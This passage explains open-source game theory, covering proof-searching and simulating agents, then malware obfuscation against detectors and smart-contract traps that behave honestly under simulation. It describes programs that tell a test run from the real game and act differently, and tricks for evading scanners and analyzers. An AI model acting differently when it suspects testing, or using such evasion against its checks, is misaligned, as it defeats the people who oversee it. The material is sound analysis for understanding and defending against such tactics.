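If both searches succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. This is impossible, because no opponent can exploit DUPOC(k). So both fail, and both agents play their defaults. DUPOC(k) defects and gets 5, and CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0.

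The result holds for every k, provided both agents use the same k and the proof system has this symmetry. In a system whose axioms set C to 0 and D to 1, exchanging the symbols might change the length of a proof, and the argument would no longer work.

Lean has checked the theorem using only its three standard axioms. An earlier formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs, and its AI pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results on its own. The November version covers 12 programs and settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings.

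Critch and colleagues described DIMCID(k), an agent that tries to preempt exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against everyone. A proof of the quoted sentence would make DIMCID(k) defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, and in logic an if-then sentence with a false first part is true. The quoted sentence would therefore be true if it were provable, and by the bounded Löb theorem it has a short enough proof.

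The following table compares the two defaults when both agents use the same large k. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second. In the last three rows, the opponent is too complex for either agent to prove anything about its move.

| Opponent | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| CUPOD(k) | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
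| Complex program that always defects | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Complex program that always cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Complex program that makes the same move as its opponent | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two copies of DUPOC(k) are a program equilibrium. A player who switched to another program could get more than 3 only by defecting while DUPOC(k) cooperates, which never happens. Two copies of CUPOD(k) are not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to DUPOC(k) would get 5 instead of 1. CUPOD does better than DUPOC only in the last row, where the opponent would have cooperated in return but DUPOC could not prove it.

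### Default moves are hard for others to predict

An agent that acts on a failed search can be hard for other agents to analyze. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

Against DUPOC(k), this search fails, so CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. But DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it proves, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. A proof that checks every candidate would take far more than k symbols, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, both agents get 3; otherwise, DUPOC(k) defects and gets 5, and CupodTrollBot(k) gets 0.

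The nine unsettled pairings all depend on questions of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough proof in any of them would settle an open problem in logic, which asks how many symbols a system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of up to n symbols.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty, since it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. With unlimited proofs, FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate, as shown earlier. With a limit of k, nobody knows whether DUPOC(k) and a bounded PrudentBot both cooperate or both defect. Barasz and colleagues updated their paper in 2021 to state that bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved.

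### The diagonal opponent

An author can also write a program that a particular analyzer is certain to fail on. Suppose the reader uses an analyzer A that predicts how one program will play against another. A always stops and answers "cooperates", "defects" or "unknown". The opponent's program *z* finds A in the reader's source code, runs it on itself and does the opposite of any definite answer:

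```
z, reading opponent Y:
    verdict := A's prediction of how z plays against Y
    if verdict = "cooperates" then return D
    if verdict = "defects" then return C
    return D
```

*z* can refer to its own text using Howard's trick with quotation marks. It would defect if A answered "cooperates" and cooperate if A answered "defects". Either answer would be false, so a sound analyzer must answer "unknown".

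This works against any analyzer that *z* has time to run, and *z* needs only a few more steps than A does. A reader with a stronger analyzer can work out that A answers "unknown" and that *z* therefore defects. But an author can then write another version of *z* to defeat the stronger analyzer.

Since A always answers "unknown", only the last line of *z* matters, and the author can choose it freely. The table shows the reader's payoff first and the author's second:

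| | *z* ends with "return D" | *z* ends with "return C" |
|---|---|---|
| Reader defects on "unknown" | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Reader cooperates on "unknown" | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

These are the payoffs of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The reader's move no longer depends on what *z* will do, so the author does better with "return D" whatever the reader's default is. Against a reader like DUPOC, an author who writes "return C" gets 0 instead of 1. A reader who expects authors to realize this should defect on "unknown".

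Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. They say a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomization are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

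### How much evidence justifies cooperation

Defecting on every "unknown" has a drawback, as the last row of the earlier table shows. A reader may have evidence weaker than a proof, such as how similar programs have behaved. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the reader with probability q, and otherwise defects.

If the reader cooperates, it gets R with probability q and S with probability 1 − q, so its expected payoff is qR + (1 − q)S. If it defects, the opponent defects in both cases, so the reader gets P. Cooperation is better if

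qR + (1 − q)S > P, which means q > (P − S)/(R − S).

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. It is below 1/2 because a false refusal lowers the reader's payoff by 2, while a false acceptance lowers it by only 1. With Howard's lower reward of 2 for mutual cooperation, either error would lower the payoff by 1, and the threshold would be 1/2.

The temptation payoff T does not appear in the formula because this opponent never cooperates with a reader that defects. If the opponent also has a probability c of cooperating whatever the reader does, cooperating gives the reader 3(q + c) and defecting gives 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Cooperating is then better only if q > (1 + c)/3. If c is 0.2, for example, q must exceed 0.4. A reader that only maximizes its own payoff therefore needs evidence that the opponent's move depends on the reader's, not just that the opponent will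 probably cooperate.

A program can sometimes prove a bound on the probability that its opponent cooperates, even when the opponent's move is random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC for programs that choose their moves at random. If it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 0.95.

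A reader that is unsure which program it faces has no such guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues study a variant of DUPOC that receives a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. It checks each program separately and cooperates if the ones that provably cooperate have a total probability of at least α. Opponents can exploit this agent because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs that passed.

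A higher α makes the agent safer but cooperation harder to reach. In experiments with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each player learned about which program the other had submitted. With α = 0.5, full cooperation became possible in equilibrium once players received 14% of the information needed to identify the opponent's program. With α = 0.8 they needed 48%, and with α = 1 all of it. These figures are for signals based on the programs' behavior, and they assume that proofs of failed searches are too long to find.

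Levine points to logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved yet, such as "this opponent cooperates". A logical inductor treats each probability as the price of a bet on the statement, and updates the prices as new proofs arrive. No trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profit by betting at these prices. A limited profit is still possible, so the probability assigned to one particular opponent cooperating can be badly wrong.

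### Why a hostile author makes q hard to estimate

An estimate of q usually comes from programs that resemble the opponent, but a hostile author can choose what the program resembles. The two versions of *z* differ only in their last line, and A returns "unknown" for both, so a reader that relies on A cannot predict one version's behavior from the other's. If the reader uses other clues, such as coding style or results on test inputs, the author can find them in the reader's source code and imitate them. The author can also run the estimator on successive drafts until one scores above the threshold.

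The estimate also changes how authors behave. Suppose a reader has met 100 programs that its analyzer could not decide, of which 60 copied its move and 40 defected. The reader estimates q at 0.6 and cooperates with the next such program, expecting 1.8 points instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Authors now get 3 points for a program that copies the reader's move and 5 for one that defects. After another 80 defectors that look the same, only 60 of 180 programs have copied the reader's move, which is exactly 1/3, so cooperation no longer has any advantage. By cooperating, the reader has scored 0 instead of 1 against each of those 80.

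DUPOC does not have this problem, because soundness holds even for programs written by hostile authors. An estimate of q applies only to programs like those it was based on. The estimate is more trustworthy if the opponent's author could not have known how the reader decides, for example because the opponent's program was written before the reader.

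## Running the opponent instead of reading it

A reader that can't prove anything about an opponent's program can still run it and see what it does. Programmers call this dynamic analysis. Malware analysts do it in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a harmful program can't cause damage.

Running the code defeats many of the tricks described so far. Code behind an opaque predicate never executes, so it doesn't affect what the reader sees. The player that used eval to hide its defection must decode the hidden text to defect, so a single run ends in D.

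A series of runs shows only part of what a program can do. This limitation matters less in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where the reader only needs the opponent's move on one input.

### How two programs can run each other and still finish

As explained earlier, two programs that each run the other and copy its move never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra line:

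```
ε-grounded FairBot, reading opponent X:
    with probability ε, return C
    otherwise run X on the source code of ε-grounded FairBot
        and return the move that X makes
```

Here ε is a small number such as 0.01. When two copies meet, each run usually starts another, until one returns C without running its opponent. Each earlier run then copies that C, so both players cooperate.

The chain contains exactly k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, so it averages (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 1/ε levels including the real run. If ε is 0.01, the averages are 99 simulations and 100 levels, but about 0.7% of chains have 500 simulations or more. A game with a deadline has to allow time for these longer chains.

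Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The run that returns C without running the opponent corresponds to the first round, and each run above it corresponds to the next round.

### When defecting does not pay

If ε is too large, an opponent can gain by exploiting the unconditional cooperation. A program that always defects gets 5 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. This exceeds the 3 points for mutual cooperation only if ε is greater than 1/2.

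Defecting only some of the time can be more profitable. Suppose the opponent defects with probability d whenever it runs. The simulated run and the real run use different random numbers, so their results are independent. ε-grounded FairBot defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulation ends in D, so it cooperates with probability c = 1 − (1 − ε)d. The opponent's average payoff is

(1 − d) · 3c + d · (5c + 1 − c) = 3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

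If ε is at most 1/3, the opponent's expected payoff never exceeds 3. If ε is larger, a small d raises it slightly above 3. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium when ε is positive and at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3 because it sets the payoff for defecting alone at 4 instead of 5.

The calculation covers every program that finishes, because d is the only property of the opponent that matters. A hostile author therefore gains nothing by obfuscating the code. Unlike DUPOC, ε-grounded FairBot also reaches mutual cooperation with a program that copies its opponent's move but is too complex for proofs. However, it is slightly exploitable, because it scores 1 − ε on average instead of 1 against a program that always defects. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

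Most of the computation in a long chain is wasted. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld suggests that a program could check whether its opponent is another ε-grounded FairBot and, if so, draw the length of the chain at random instead of running all the simulations.

### Playing against agents that search for proofs

ε-grounded FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, at least if there is no limit on the length of proofs. If DUPOC cooperates, then both branches of ε-grounded FairBot return C. A proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, and so would make ε-grounded FairBot cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. In practice, ε-grounded FairBot would have to wait for DUPOC's proof search to finish each time it ran DUPOC.

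PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot does this only with probability 1 − ε. The *Note* therefore relaxes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two bots then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

### Three or more players

With two opponents to simulate, each run would start 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. This is more than one if ε is below 1/2, so the runs multiply faster than they end.

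*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulation is closer than its parent to the first number below ε, where all of them stop. Many simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can avoid most of the computation. A program can't use the list to detect that it is being simulated, because an endless random list with its first few numbers missing looks like any other.

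With a shared list, these programs can sustain essentially the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs. Players may also have private random numbers, which the others can't predict. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program's move depends on its private numbers, so the other programs check whether it reads them, and can punish it if it does.

Without a shared list, simulation supports fewer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this only by both hiring a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9.

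Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4, and makes the same choice in every simulation a given player runs. The other two use different random numbers, so each independently detects the plan with probability 3/4. Both hire a lawyer in only 9/16 of cases, and the first pirate averages 10.75. Other punishments also leave the first pirate with more than 10, so these programs can't sustain full cooperation here.

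### When running the opponent costs money

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In the main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk away, or pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first.

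Without simulation, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice walks away. With it, there is also an equilibrium in which both gain:

- **Bobble defects 7% of the time.** Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, so at 7% it is worth exactly what it costs.
- **Alice simulates 5/6 of the time and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly.** If Bobble defects, it gets $150,000 with probability 1/6, an average of $25,000, which is also what it gets by cooperating.

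On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If simulation cost only $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs.

Simulation doesn't always help. In a zero-sum game, it benefits only the player who simulates. In other games, it can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

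### Programs that recognize a test

Kovařík and his coauthors assume that the AI either can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. An AI that could do both could cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. Alice would then pay $7,000 for the simulation and lose another $100,000. An opponent that could tell ε-grounded FairBot's simulations from the real game could get 5 every time. The earlier formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that d is the same in both.

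One way an opponent can detect a test run is by its input. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a reader that tries to avoid long chains by running its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperating if the opponent does. But the opponent can check whose code it received, then cooperate with simple programs that ignore their opponent and defect against the actual reader. ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by giving the opponent its own source code, as in the real game.

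Another solution is to use a stand-in that could also be the real opponent. Oesterheld describes to Filan an author who picks a program at random from a list. The first is CooperateBot, and each later program cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with the one before it. An opponent that receives CooperateBot's code can't tell whether it is playing for real or being tested by a later program. Only the last program on the list is never used as a test.

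### Traps on a public blockchain

Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by a network of computers, runs small programs called smart contracts, which can hold money. Anyone can inspect a contract's code or simulate a transaction before sending it.

Some early traps targeted people who read the code. *The Art of The Scam* (Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studies honeypots, contracts that seem to have a flaw that lets anyone who first pays in some money take the contract's funds. One example appears to pay out its whole balance to anyone who sends at least that much. But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the code runs, so if the contract already holds any money, the balance is always larger than the payment and the contract keeps everything. The condition works like an opaque predicate aimed at humans, and a single realistic simulation would expose it.

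The researchers' tool scanned more than 2 million contracts and flagged 690 as honeypots. They checked flagged contracts by hand and confirmed that 87% were honeypots. The honeypots had taken over $90,000 from 240 victims.

Later traps targeted trading bots. A "sandwich" bot looks for someone else's pending purchase, buys the same token first to push up the price, and sells right after that purchase goes through. In March 2021, the trader Nathan Worsley released a token called Salmonella and placed purchases of it as bait. The token worked normally for its owner but gave everyone else only 10% of what they bought, while logging the full amount. According to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021), Worsley made 130 ether, about $250,000, from this and a similar token.

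Bot owners responded by simulating trades and skipping any that made no profit, as Zellic's *Your Sandwich Is My Lunch* describes. Attackers then looked for differences between the simulation and the live blockchain. A token that detects such a difference can deliver the full amount in the simulation and only a fraction in the real trade.

A contract can also change its behavior after a series of honest trades. On June 20, 2026, the well-known sandwich bot JaredFromSubway lost about $7.5 million. To trade, the bot had to give other contracts permission to withdraw some of its tokens. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* (2026) explains that the attacker's contracts at first used up these permissions as expected. After nearly a day, the attacker changed a stored setting so that the contracts left the permissions open. The attacker later used them all at once.

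The bait trades made small but real profits, according to Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026). A simulation that checked only for profit would therefore have predicted the profit correctly without showing whether the trade was safe. The bot never checked whether any permissions were left over.

### When a simulation is conclusive

A program's move depends on its code, its input, any random numbers it uses and anything else it can observe. If all of these are the same in the simulation and the real game, and the simulation finishes, the real move must match the simulated one.

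The code has to include any stored data that affects it. The June 2026 attacker needed to change only one setting, without replacing any code. The simulation must also hide every sign that it is a test, such as a different clock, machine or number of remaining steps.

If the reader doesn't have the opponent's random numbers, a simulation shows only what the opponent might do. An opponent that defects 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of cooperating in all of 100 simulations. More simulations give a better estimate of the probability, but they never show what the next move will be. ε-grounded FairBot doesn't need to know the next move, because one sample is enough to make defection unprofitable on average.

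A simulation that runs out of time doesn't show what move the opponent would have made. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second, copies its move if it has produced one, and otherwise defects. BudgetBot can therefore defect against a slow program that would have cooperated.

Unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, trading bots can put a check in the same transaction as the trade, so that Ethereum reverses the trade if the check fails. Because the check applies to the real trade, it doesn't matter whether the token can recognize a simulation.

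## Malware as a test of analyzing hostile code

Malware has real authors who profit when an analysis fails, whereas most players in program games exist only in papers. Antivirus companies have tried to detect malware since the 1980s, and this contest shows which tricks work in practice and what they require of each side.

### Why no detector is perfect

A computer virus is a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can always tell viruses from other programs. Suppose a detector D could. An author could then write this program:

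```
if D classifies this program as "not a virus" then
    infect another program
```

The program infects other programs exactly when D classifies it as harmless, so D is wrong whichever answer it gives. The player *z* described earlier uses the same trick against an analyzer that predicts its move.

*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, mentions a small gap in this proof. D might itself be a virus, in which case running D would infect something and the verdict "virus" would be correct. Cohen later closed the gap with a proof based on the halting problem.

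Chess and White went further and described a single virus that no program can detect without error, even after analysts have studied a sample completely. The virus contains a subroutine that it can replace whenever it copies itself, and it spreads only if this subroutine returns "false" when applied to the virus. For every detector, some variant of the virus has that detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags this variant, the variant doesn't spread, so the alarm is false. If the detector doesn't flag it, the variant spreads, so the detector has missed a virus.

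Both results are about detectors that never make a mistake. A detector that is allowed to raise false alarms could flag everything built like Chess and White's virus.

Cohen also observed that any particular virus can be detected, but every detector misses at least one virus. His sample virus put the line 1234567 at the start of every infected file, so a computer could block it by refusing to run files that begin with that line. A virus author who knew about this check could evade it by changing the line to 123456.

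### From byte sequences to behavior

Early virus scanners worked much like Cohen's check. They searched files for a signature, a sequence of bytes from the body of a known virus. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, tested how easily a virus writer could get around this. They took four viruses that three commercial scanners all detected, inserted "nop" instructions, which do nothing, and shuffled the code, adding jumps so that it still ran in the original order. None of the scanners detected any of the altered viruses. The nops alone were enough to get the Chernobyl virus past Norton's scanner.

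A scanner can allow for any number of nops between the bytes of a signature, but a virus writer can then insert other useless instructions, such as adding 1 to a number and subtracting it again. Christodorescu and Jha therefore built SAFE, a detector that analyzes what instructions do. It works out the order in which they can run, which undoes the shuffling, and skips those it recognizes as having no effect. Its patterns use placeholders for registers, so they still match when registers are renamed. SAFE detected all four altered viruses, but the test covered only two tricks, both of which SAFE's designers had prepared for.

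A later detector used templates for whole behaviors, such as a loop that decrypts data into memory followed by a jump to that memory. For each template, it returned "yes" or "don't know". Selçuk and colleagues report a test on seven variants each of three email worms, which are programs that spread by mailing themselves. The detector found every variant of Netsky and Bagle but missed Sober because the prototype couldn't follow calls to a Visual Basic library. It raised no false alarms on a collection of harmless programs, although it couldn't disassemble 2.22% of them.

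### Opaque constants

The people who wrote those worms had not designed them to defeat this kind of detector. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) investigated what a malware writer who knew about semantic detection could do.

Their main tool is the opaque constant, code that always produces the same number but makes that number hard for an analyzer to determine. In the simple version, a loop makes 32 passes, and on each pass a random bit selects one of two calculations. Two final instructions then overwrite everything that depended on the random bits. An analyzer must check 2³² paths, about 4 billion, if it follows every one, and if it approximates instead, it can't determine the number because of the loss of precision described earlier.

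Machine code is full of constants, including the addresses that jumps lead to. Replacing these constants let Moser and colleagues hide where a program jumps, where it stores its data and which library functions it calls. Their tool rewrites compiled programs, so it doesn't need the source code.

They rewrote three worms, one version of Klez and two of MyDoom, and checked that they still worked. They then tested the new versions against five detectors that had all recognized the originals. Two of the four commercial scanners, Kaspersky and Ikarus, missed all three worms. The other two, McAfee and AntiVir, each still caught two of the three, because their signatures included bytes from the worms' data, which the tool had not changed. Changing those bytes got the worms past these two scanners as well.

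The fifth detector used model checking, which searches a program's possible paths for a pattern. Here the pattern was getting the name of the program's own file from Windows and then copying that file. The detector missed all three worms because it could no longer disassemble the obfuscated code properly. When Moser and colleagues turned off the part of the obfuscation that caused this, the detector still couldn't identify the library functions for these two steps. Even if it had, it could not have confirmed that both calls used the same file name.

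Disguising a large set of Linux programs with the simple constants increased their code size by 237% on average. Programs that mostly compute took about 50% longer to run, and the most affected took almost twice as long. Moser and colleagues consider these increases acceptable, especially for malware, which runs on someone else's computer. The rewriting was fairly reliable, with 11 of 774 Linux programs crashing afterwards.

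### Recognizing a formula without solving it

A defender who knows how the simple constants work can adapt an analyzer to them. Moser and colleagues therefore designed a stronger version based on 3SAT, the hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each about three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. The obfuscator writes a list of conditions that cannot all hold. When the program runs, it picks random values for the variables and tests them against the list. The test always fails, so its result is a constant, but an analyzer can be sure of this only after showing that no values would pass. The program usually checks fewer than seven conditions before one fails. With long lists, however, the code sometimes grew to 30 times its original size.

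Moser and colleagues called this provably hard to analyze. Sheridan and Sherr (2016), in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, object that 3SAT is known to be hard only in the worst case, and that many randomly generated lists of conditions are easy. They repair the argument by choosing conditions at random, with six conditions per variable. For such lists, any proof by resolution, a standard method, that the conditions cannot all be met almost certainly grows exponentially in length with the number of variables. An analyzer that must keep every branch until it proves by resolution that the branch is dead therefore needs exponential time.

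They then defeated their own construction with a much easier method. It checks three things:

- Every condition has three variables.
- The variables appear about as evenly as they would in a random list.
- There are at least six conditions per variable.

If all three hold, the method deletes the branch without proving that it can never run, because a random list of that many conditions can almost never be satisfied. It finds every predicate of this type that passes the test for evenness. The chance that it deletes a branch that could run is below 5.33 in a million.

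That figure assumes that the formulas in a program are random, and Sheridan and Sherr did not try the method on malware. A hostile author could look for a list of conditions that seems random but that one secret set of values satisfies, and write harmful code that runs only when the conditions are met. The usual way to make such a list is to start with the secret values and keep only the conditions they satisfy. This leaves a measurable bias in the list, and Sheridan and Sherr argue that no known method avoids it.

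A reader that can refuse a program doesn't have to decide whether the branch is dead. Ordinary software has little reason to test random values against a random 3SAT formula, so such a test is reason enough to refuse the program. Hiding what code does is easier than hiding that it has been obfuscated. Sheridan and Sherr suspect that all such constructions have this weakness, because an obfuscator has to generate hard problems with known answers, and these are likely to have recognizable features.

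### Obfuscation in real malware

X-Tunnel is malware used by APT28, a hacking group that many analysts link to Russian intelligence. It helps other malware reach its operators from machines without internet access. *Targeting Infeasibility Questions on Obfuscated Codes* (David, Bardin and Marion, 2016) reports more than 10,000 opaque predicates in each of two obfuscated samples, all using one of just two formulas.

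In one formula, 7y² − 1 never equals x² when x and y are integers. If they were equal, x² + y² would be 8y² − 1, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. Squares leave only 0, 1 or 4, so the sum of two squares can't leave 7.

To find the predicates, David and colleagues looked at only the last few instructions before each branch and used a solver to determine whether any values could make the program take it. This took less than two hours per sample and let them discard almost half of the instructions. In the larger sample, the method wrongly flagged 8.6% of the conditional jumps as opaque and missed another 3% that were. The researchers could recognize most of these errors because the malware's author had used just two formulas.

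*LOOP* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes better disguises, including predicates that are opaque only in context. The test "x² − 4x + 3 > 0" looks like an ordinary comparison and fails for some numbers, but it always succeeds if the program has already checked that x is greater than 3. Another kind uses two consecutive tests that always agree, with the same instructions on both routes. Either route can run, so a reader can't find the trick by looking for code that never runs.

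Ming and colleagues also detect opaque predicates. Their tool records a run, turns its branch conditions into formulas and uses a solver to check whether earlier conditions imply later ones. It missed none in their tests, but it can check only branches that the recorded run reaches.

Christodorescu and Jha cite a proof that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its text reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. They conclude that an author probably can't hide malicious behavior completely. However, the proof relies on specially constructed functions, and a malware author only needs to hide one property from one scanner.

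### Packing and waiting

A simpler way to hide code is to use a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it at run time. The file then contains no readable copy of the malware for a scanner to search. A polymorphic virus encrypts itself, using a new key and a rewritten decryption routine for each copy.

Packed code has to unpack itself before it can run. Scanners can exploit this by running a file in an emulator and repeatedly searching its memory for signatures. The research tool PolyUnpack needs no signatures. It first lists the instruction sequences in the file, then runs the program step by step and reports any sequence that is not on the list. Selçuk and colleagues report that PolyUnpack identified many packed samples that a popular signature-based tool had missed. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever unpack and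 run hidden code.

Malware authors responded with programs that behave harmlessly while being analyzed. *Analyzing Memory Accesses in Obfuscated x86 Executables* (2005) describes "picky" viruses, which do harm only on some runs. It also points out that every emulator has to stop eventually, so a virus can start with a loop that outlasts the emulation. Other malware waits for a certain date or for a command over the network.

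A reader can search for such triggers without waiting for them to occur. MineSweeper, another tool in the survey by Selçuk and colleagues, explores a program's branches, records the condition for reaching each one, and uses a solver to find an input that meets it. It found the trigger in every piece of malware its designers tried, in 2 to 28 minutes. They did not claim that it would always succeed, because a malware author can make the condition as hard to solve as necessary.

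### Language models as malware analysts

Language models can now do part of an analyst's work. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) tested them on obfuscated JavaScript malware. On average, they scored 28.85% higher than older tools at simplifying the code, but the simplified programs often behaved differently from the originals. The simplified code also resembled the collected samples less than in tests on ordinary programs, mostly because the malware was already obfuscated when the researchers collected it, so successfully cleaned code had to look different from the samples.

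*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found a similar pattern for malware in machine code. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reduced a common measure of code complexity by about 60% and simplified misleading branches, but it had trouble preserving what the program computes when the obfuscation used complicated arithmetic. ChatDEOB, a model fine-tuned for deobfuscation, was best at preserving it. Much stronger models have come out since DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, so the result probably understates what language models can do today.

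A readable version that behaves differently from the original is dangerous for a reader that has to act on it. For example, if a language model cleans up an opponent's program and removes the line "return D" because it looks like junk, the reader sees a program that always cooperates. A human analyst can use the simplified code as a guide and check the important parts against the original, but a gate would need a proof that the two versions behave alike.

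Some tasks produce answers that are easier to check. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) examines how well models recover indicators of compromise from obfuscated and encrypted code. These indicators are traces that help defenders recognize an attack, such as the address of the attacker's server. An analyst can check a recovered address against the network traffic from a test run without relying on the model's understanding of the rest of the program.

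Machine learning can also classify files without making them readable. De Sutter mentions systems that treat a program's bytes as an image. Some are trained to sort malware and others to identify which obfuscation an author used. The reader has the advantage in the second task because it requires only noticing that something is hidden.

Benchmarks of this kind test a model on a fixed set of programs, so a high score doesn't show how many drafts a hostile author with access to that model would need to fool it.

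### Scanners compared with players that can refuse

Like CUPOD, a virus scanner has a permissive default: it lets a program run unless it finds evidence of harm. The tricks described here all exploit this default. Moser and colleagues only had to keep the scanner from identifying a worm, and the scanner then let it run. The same obfuscation would achieve nothing against DUPOC, which defects when it finds no proof. The poor record of malware scanners is therefore not evidence that hostile authors would exploit a player that refuses by default.

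Scanners can't easily use DUPOC's default, because honest companies obfuscate their software too. Moser and colleagues noticed that their rewritten programs were easy to recognize, since they had many "return" instructions but no matching "call" instructions. They still advised against treating such signs as proof of malware, because a scanner would then block legitimate products. David and colleagues put one small, harmless program through various free and commercial packers. In the packed versions they found 420 opaque predicates and 149 places where the code tampered with return addresses. Some software stores ban obfuscated code, but a scanner on a personal computer has to handle the software the owner already uses.

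The consequences of errors also differ. Suppose that running a useful program is worth 1 to a user, running malware is worth −999, and refusing is worth 0. The user should run an unknown program only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be honest, whereas the threshold in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example was one third. If one program in 10,000 is malware, running unknown programs is still the better policy. If one obfuscated program in 100 is malware, the user should refuse all obfuscated programs, including the 99 in 100 that are honest. A scanner's permissive default makes sense only because most software is honest. A player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can't count on honest opponents, because every author gains by defecting undetected.

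A player also loses less by refusing. It loses at most 2 points when it turns away a program that would have cooperated in return, and people who write programs for the game can leave out the obfuscation. Some may still have a reason to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets, and a player that refuses by default would lose them as partners.

A player also has an easier question to answer than a malware scanner does. A scanner looks for any kind of harm on any future input, and harm is hard to define. Cohen pointed out that a compiler used to compile a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition. A player in a single Prisoner's Dilemma needs to know only what the opponent does on one input, so packing and hidden triggers are much less useful against a player that can run the opponent undetected.

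Malware authors can buy a scanner, test drafts against it until it misses one, and send that one to millions of users. Cohen foresaw this in 1984, writing that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay below it. He suggested adaptive thresholds and different defenses for different users. A player that accepts programs because they look honest has the same weakness as a scanner, but DUPOC, as explained earlier, does not.

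Statistical signs of obfuscation are therefore safer as a reason to refuse than as a reason to accept. The packer ASPack shows how accepting code based on these signs can go wrong. It contains a condition that appears to be opaque, because an instruction just before it sets the tested value to 0. But David and colleagues found that the program later changes this instruction to set the value to 1, and the supposedly dead branch runs. A reader that had deleted the branch would have approved the program without examining that code.

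Unlike a player in a single game, antivirus companies can learn from the first victims, write a signature for the new malware and send it to everyone else. De Sutter adds that once someone publishes a tool that undoes an obfuscation, every other analyst can use it. A player that wrongly accepts a defector finds out only when the game is over and it has scored 0.

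## Questions that are decidable but too expensive to answer

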